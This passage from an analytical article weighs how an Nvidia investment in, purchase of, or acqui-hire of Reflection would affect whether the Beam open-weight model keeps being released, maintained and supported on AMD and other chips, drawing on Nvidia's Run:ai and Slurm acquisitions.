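If Nvidia only invested or supplied chips, Reflection's managers and board would still choose what to publish. Reflection's website says the company is staying open so that a few companies do not capture the power of superintelligence. Nobody outside the company could enforce that aim, but Reflection has a commercial reason to stay open, because openness is its sales pitch. When Reflection announced Beam, Laskin said, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open" (Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*).

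An investment would make Reflection's next release more likely, but would do little to guarantee that it was open. A $2 billion investment would cover less than a year of the company's compute contracts, and the easiest way to earn more might be to reserve its best model for paying customers.

If Nvidia bought Reflection outright, it would decide whether to keep publishing Beam. It could easily afford to, since Reflection's compute contracts cost about $2.1 billion a year, or three days of Nvidia's profit at its October-quarter rate. It may also have a stronger reason to publish than Reflection does, because it earns its money from chips. But Nvidia might decide it needs only one large model family and choose Nemotron. Beam's users would then still have an open model, but they would have to test it and adapt their software to it.

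In an acqui-hire, Nvidia would choose what Reflection's researchers worked on. Reflection's board would keep the Beam name and the right to publish a successor, but it would have almost nobody left to train one. The researchers' next model would probably be a Nemotron model, which Nvidia might well publish.

| | Who decides on the next release | Who pays for training and support | Support for other companies' chips |
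|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | Reflection | Reflection, from new investors or sales | Reflection is free to add it |
| Investment or chip supply | Reflection, subject to any rights Nvidia negotiates | Reflection, partly with Nvidia's money | Reflection may promise to use only Nvidia chips itself |
| Full purchase | Nvidia | Nvidia | Nvidia decides how much to help |
| Acqui-hire | Nvidia for the researchers' work, Reflection's board for Beam | Nvidia for new models; possibly nobody for Beam | Mostly up to other chipmakers |

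In August 2026 the White House finalized an exemption from security review for open-weight models, according to FutureSearch. This gives any owner of Reflection one more reason to publish its models' weights.

### Beam without the people who made it

An acqui-hire would leave Beam working as before, at least for a while, because a model's weights do not degrade. But its knowledge would become outdated, users would find faults, and the software that runs it would change.

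Outsiders could do some of the maintenance. Deutscher reports that the October release included ready-made settings for several serving engines, the programs that run a model efficiently for many users. With these settings, the fine-tuning code and the tools for checking safeguards, a competent company could adapt Beam and keep it running. Reflection also planned to publish more training recipes, including one for self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output. Any recipes it had not published before an acqui-hire might never appear.

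Outsiders could not rebuild Beam without Reflection's private datasets and training pipeline, but they could train the existing model further. Updating its knowledge with a trillion new tokens, for example, would take 6 × 23 billion × 1 trillion, or about 1.4 × 10²³, operations by the same rule of thumb as before. If each chip performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and rented for $5 an hour, the job would take 38,000 chip-hours and cost about $190,000.

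More training on ordinary text can weaken the skills a model learned through reinforcement learning. Reflection's reinforcement learning run took about 7 million chip-hours, so repeating it would cost about $35 million at $5 per chip-hour, and a company would also need suitable practice tasks. A community of users could plausibly pay for small updates to Beam, but a true successor would need a large sponsor.

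A deal would pose more risk to organizations that pay Reflection to host or install Beam than to those that run it themselves. Another company, such as Baseten, could take over the work, because the license lets anyone sell support and warranties at their own risk. But a government agency might have to approve a new supplier first, and that supplier would know the model less well than the people who trained it.

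### Would it still run well on other chips?

Companies other than a model's developer can do some of the work of supporting a chip. AMD and a company called Embedded LLM tuned MiniMax M3, a Chinese open model, for AMD's MI355X chip, according to vLLM's *Following the Bottleneck* (2026). With 32 requests running at once, output rose from 109.1 tokens a second per chip at launch to 342.4. If the chip rented for a hypothetical $3 an hour, the cost of a million output tokens would fall from $7.64 to $2.43.

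DeepSeek V4 Pro sped up even more on the same chip. Developers working on SGLang, an open-source serving engine, raised the model's speed from 20.4 to 2,256 tokens a second per chip within 26 days of its release, according to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*. Much of that 110-fold gain reflects how slowly the model ran at first, when each user got only 2.4 tokens a second.

AMD has a strong interest in tuning any popular model for its chips, whoever owns the model. Google would have the same interest for its own chips. Nvidia could not stop either company from tuning published weights.

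But Nvidia could give itself a head start. If its engineers worked on a new model for two months before the release and AMD's got it only on release day, Nvidia's chips would look much better in the first few weeks, when many companies choose their hardware. Nvidia could also publish the best version only in its own NVFP4 number format, so users of other chips would have to convert it. The model would be open to everyone but would work best on Nvidia chips.

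Reflection could favor Nvidia's hardware over AMD's even without a purchase, since it already trains on Nvidia's and knows it best. A purchase would make this more likely, because Reflection could not then decide to help AMD against its owner's wishes.

### What Nvidia did with Run:ai and Slurm

Nvidia has twice bought companies that make software for sharing out computing work, and each time there was a promise of openness.

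Run:ai's software divides a company's AI chips among its users. When Nvidia completed its purchase of Run:ai in December 2024, the founders, Omri Geller and Ronen Dar, said they planned to make the software open-source. It supported only Nvidia chips at the time, and they said open-sourcing it would let it reach the rest of the industry. In April 2025 Nvidia published the core scheduler, KAI Scheduler, under the Apache 2.0 license but kept the wider Run:ai platform as a commercial product.

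So Nvidia partly kept the promise within about three months. It also opened code that had been private, which is the opposite of what critics usually fear. Other chipmakers can now add support for their own hardware, though Nvidia has no duty to help them.

SchedMD is the main developer of Slurm, which schedules jobs on many of the world's largest supercomputers. When Nvidia bought the company in December 2025, it promised to keep developing and distributing Slurm as open-source, vendor-neutral software. The open-source part of that promise added little, because Slurm was already under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source code.

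Nvidia could fail to keep Slurm neutral among chipmakers. Slurm could already detect AMD and Intel chips before the purchase, and Frontier, a US government supercomputer with AMD chips, uses it. Dropping that support would cause an outcry, but slower fixes for AMD's customers would be much harder to notice. One year of ownership is too short to show a pattern.

The record makes it less likely that Nvidia would suddenly close Reflection's technology, but it is weaker evidence about whether Nvidia would steer it. If Nvidia neglected the Slurm scheduler, other programmers could continue developing their own version from the source code. With the Beam model, they would have the weights but not the data or the full training code, so the threat of a rival version would do much less to restrain Nvidia.

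### Independent developers close their models too

A company can switch to closed models without being bought, as Meta and OpenAI both did. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, then kept Muse Spark closed when it came out in 2026. In October it published Muse Spark Open. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, then kept its main models closed and released no new open-weight models until 2025.

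VentureBeat reported in 2026 that Chinese companies had also begun returning to proprietary models. That would leave companies that build on Chinese models, including Cursor and Nvidia, with fewer new ones to use. The change is far from complete, since DeepSeek and Zhipu have kept publishing strong models. But Moonshot had not released the weights of its best model by late October.

An independent Reflection might also close its best models if investors wanted more revenue, so the fair comparison is between Nvidia's likely behavior and what Reflection would do under that pressure. Nvidia can afford to give models away for much longer, but one executive could end the practice.

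### Who can pay for large open models?

Arcee, a small San Francisco company, spent about $20 million on its 400-billion-parameter open model. That was roughly half the venture capital it had raised, according to The Decoder. Reflection's rent to SpaceX comes to that much every four days.

People who think large open models need a rich sponsor can point to Arcee and Reflection. Arcee could afford about one more attempt on that budget, and Reflection has far larger bills but no known way to cover them from sales. Hugging Face's experience also supports this view, since its chief executive, Clément Delangue, approached Huang about the company's future, according to Nvidia. Nvidia is already the largest contributor of open models and data to Hugging Face, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets.

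Arcee is also the best counterexample, because it produced a large open model without a sponsor of Nvidia's size. The Decoder reports that the model is weaker than the best closed ones in general reasoning but does well at agent tasks. That might be enough for a company that needs a dependable agent. Small developers can probably keep making useful open models, but not ones that keep up with the leaders year after year.

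Developers could also share the cost. If the eight original members of the Nemotron Coalition evenly split the rent for a training run like Beam's, each would pay less than $40 million. That would be nearly everything a company the size of Arcee had ever raised, so the larger members would have to pay more and would presumably want more say.

Relying on one sponsor is also risky, and Lambert expects Nvidia's generous funding for open models to end. Hartford's worry about unplanned favoritism at Hugging Face would be more serious if Nvidia also owned a leading lab. The site's staff would decide how prominently to show their own employer's models and which new models its software supported first. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open to every developer, but users would find it hard to tell whether its rankings were biased.

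Developing open models at the scale Reflection wants seems to require a rich sponsor. Users would be safer with several sponsors than with one, and Meta and Amazon already publish large models of their own. Those alternatives limit the harm Nvidia could do to users by buying Reflection, and they also weaken the argument that open models need Nvidia to buy it.

### What to look for in the deal documents

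Much of any agreement would be private, but the terms that matter to users are most likely to appear in a joint announcement, Nvidia's SEC filings or conditions that a regulator publishes. A regulator can enforce its conditions, whereas users usually can't enforce a promise made in an announcement.

| Term | Would protect users | Would mean little |
|---|---|---|
| Releases | A named license, a number of years, and a rule that the best model is included | "We remain committed to open models" |
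| Hardware | Weights in a common number format on the first day, and early access for AMD and Google | A statement that the model can run on any chip |
| Retention | Pay tied to staying on the Beam team | Pay tied only to staying at Nvidia |
| Governance | Directors independent of Nvidia who must approve any change to the license | An advisory council |
| Private material | A duty to publish the training code and data if Beam is discontinued | A license that gives them only to Nvidia |

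For an acqui-hire, the last row matters most. If Reflection published its training code and whatever data it had the right to share before the staff left, another company could try to continue the work. A neutral foundation could look after the Beam name and code, though it would still need someone to pay for the chips. The Linux Foundation has played this role for PyTorch, a widely used AI programming library, since Meta handed it over in 2022.
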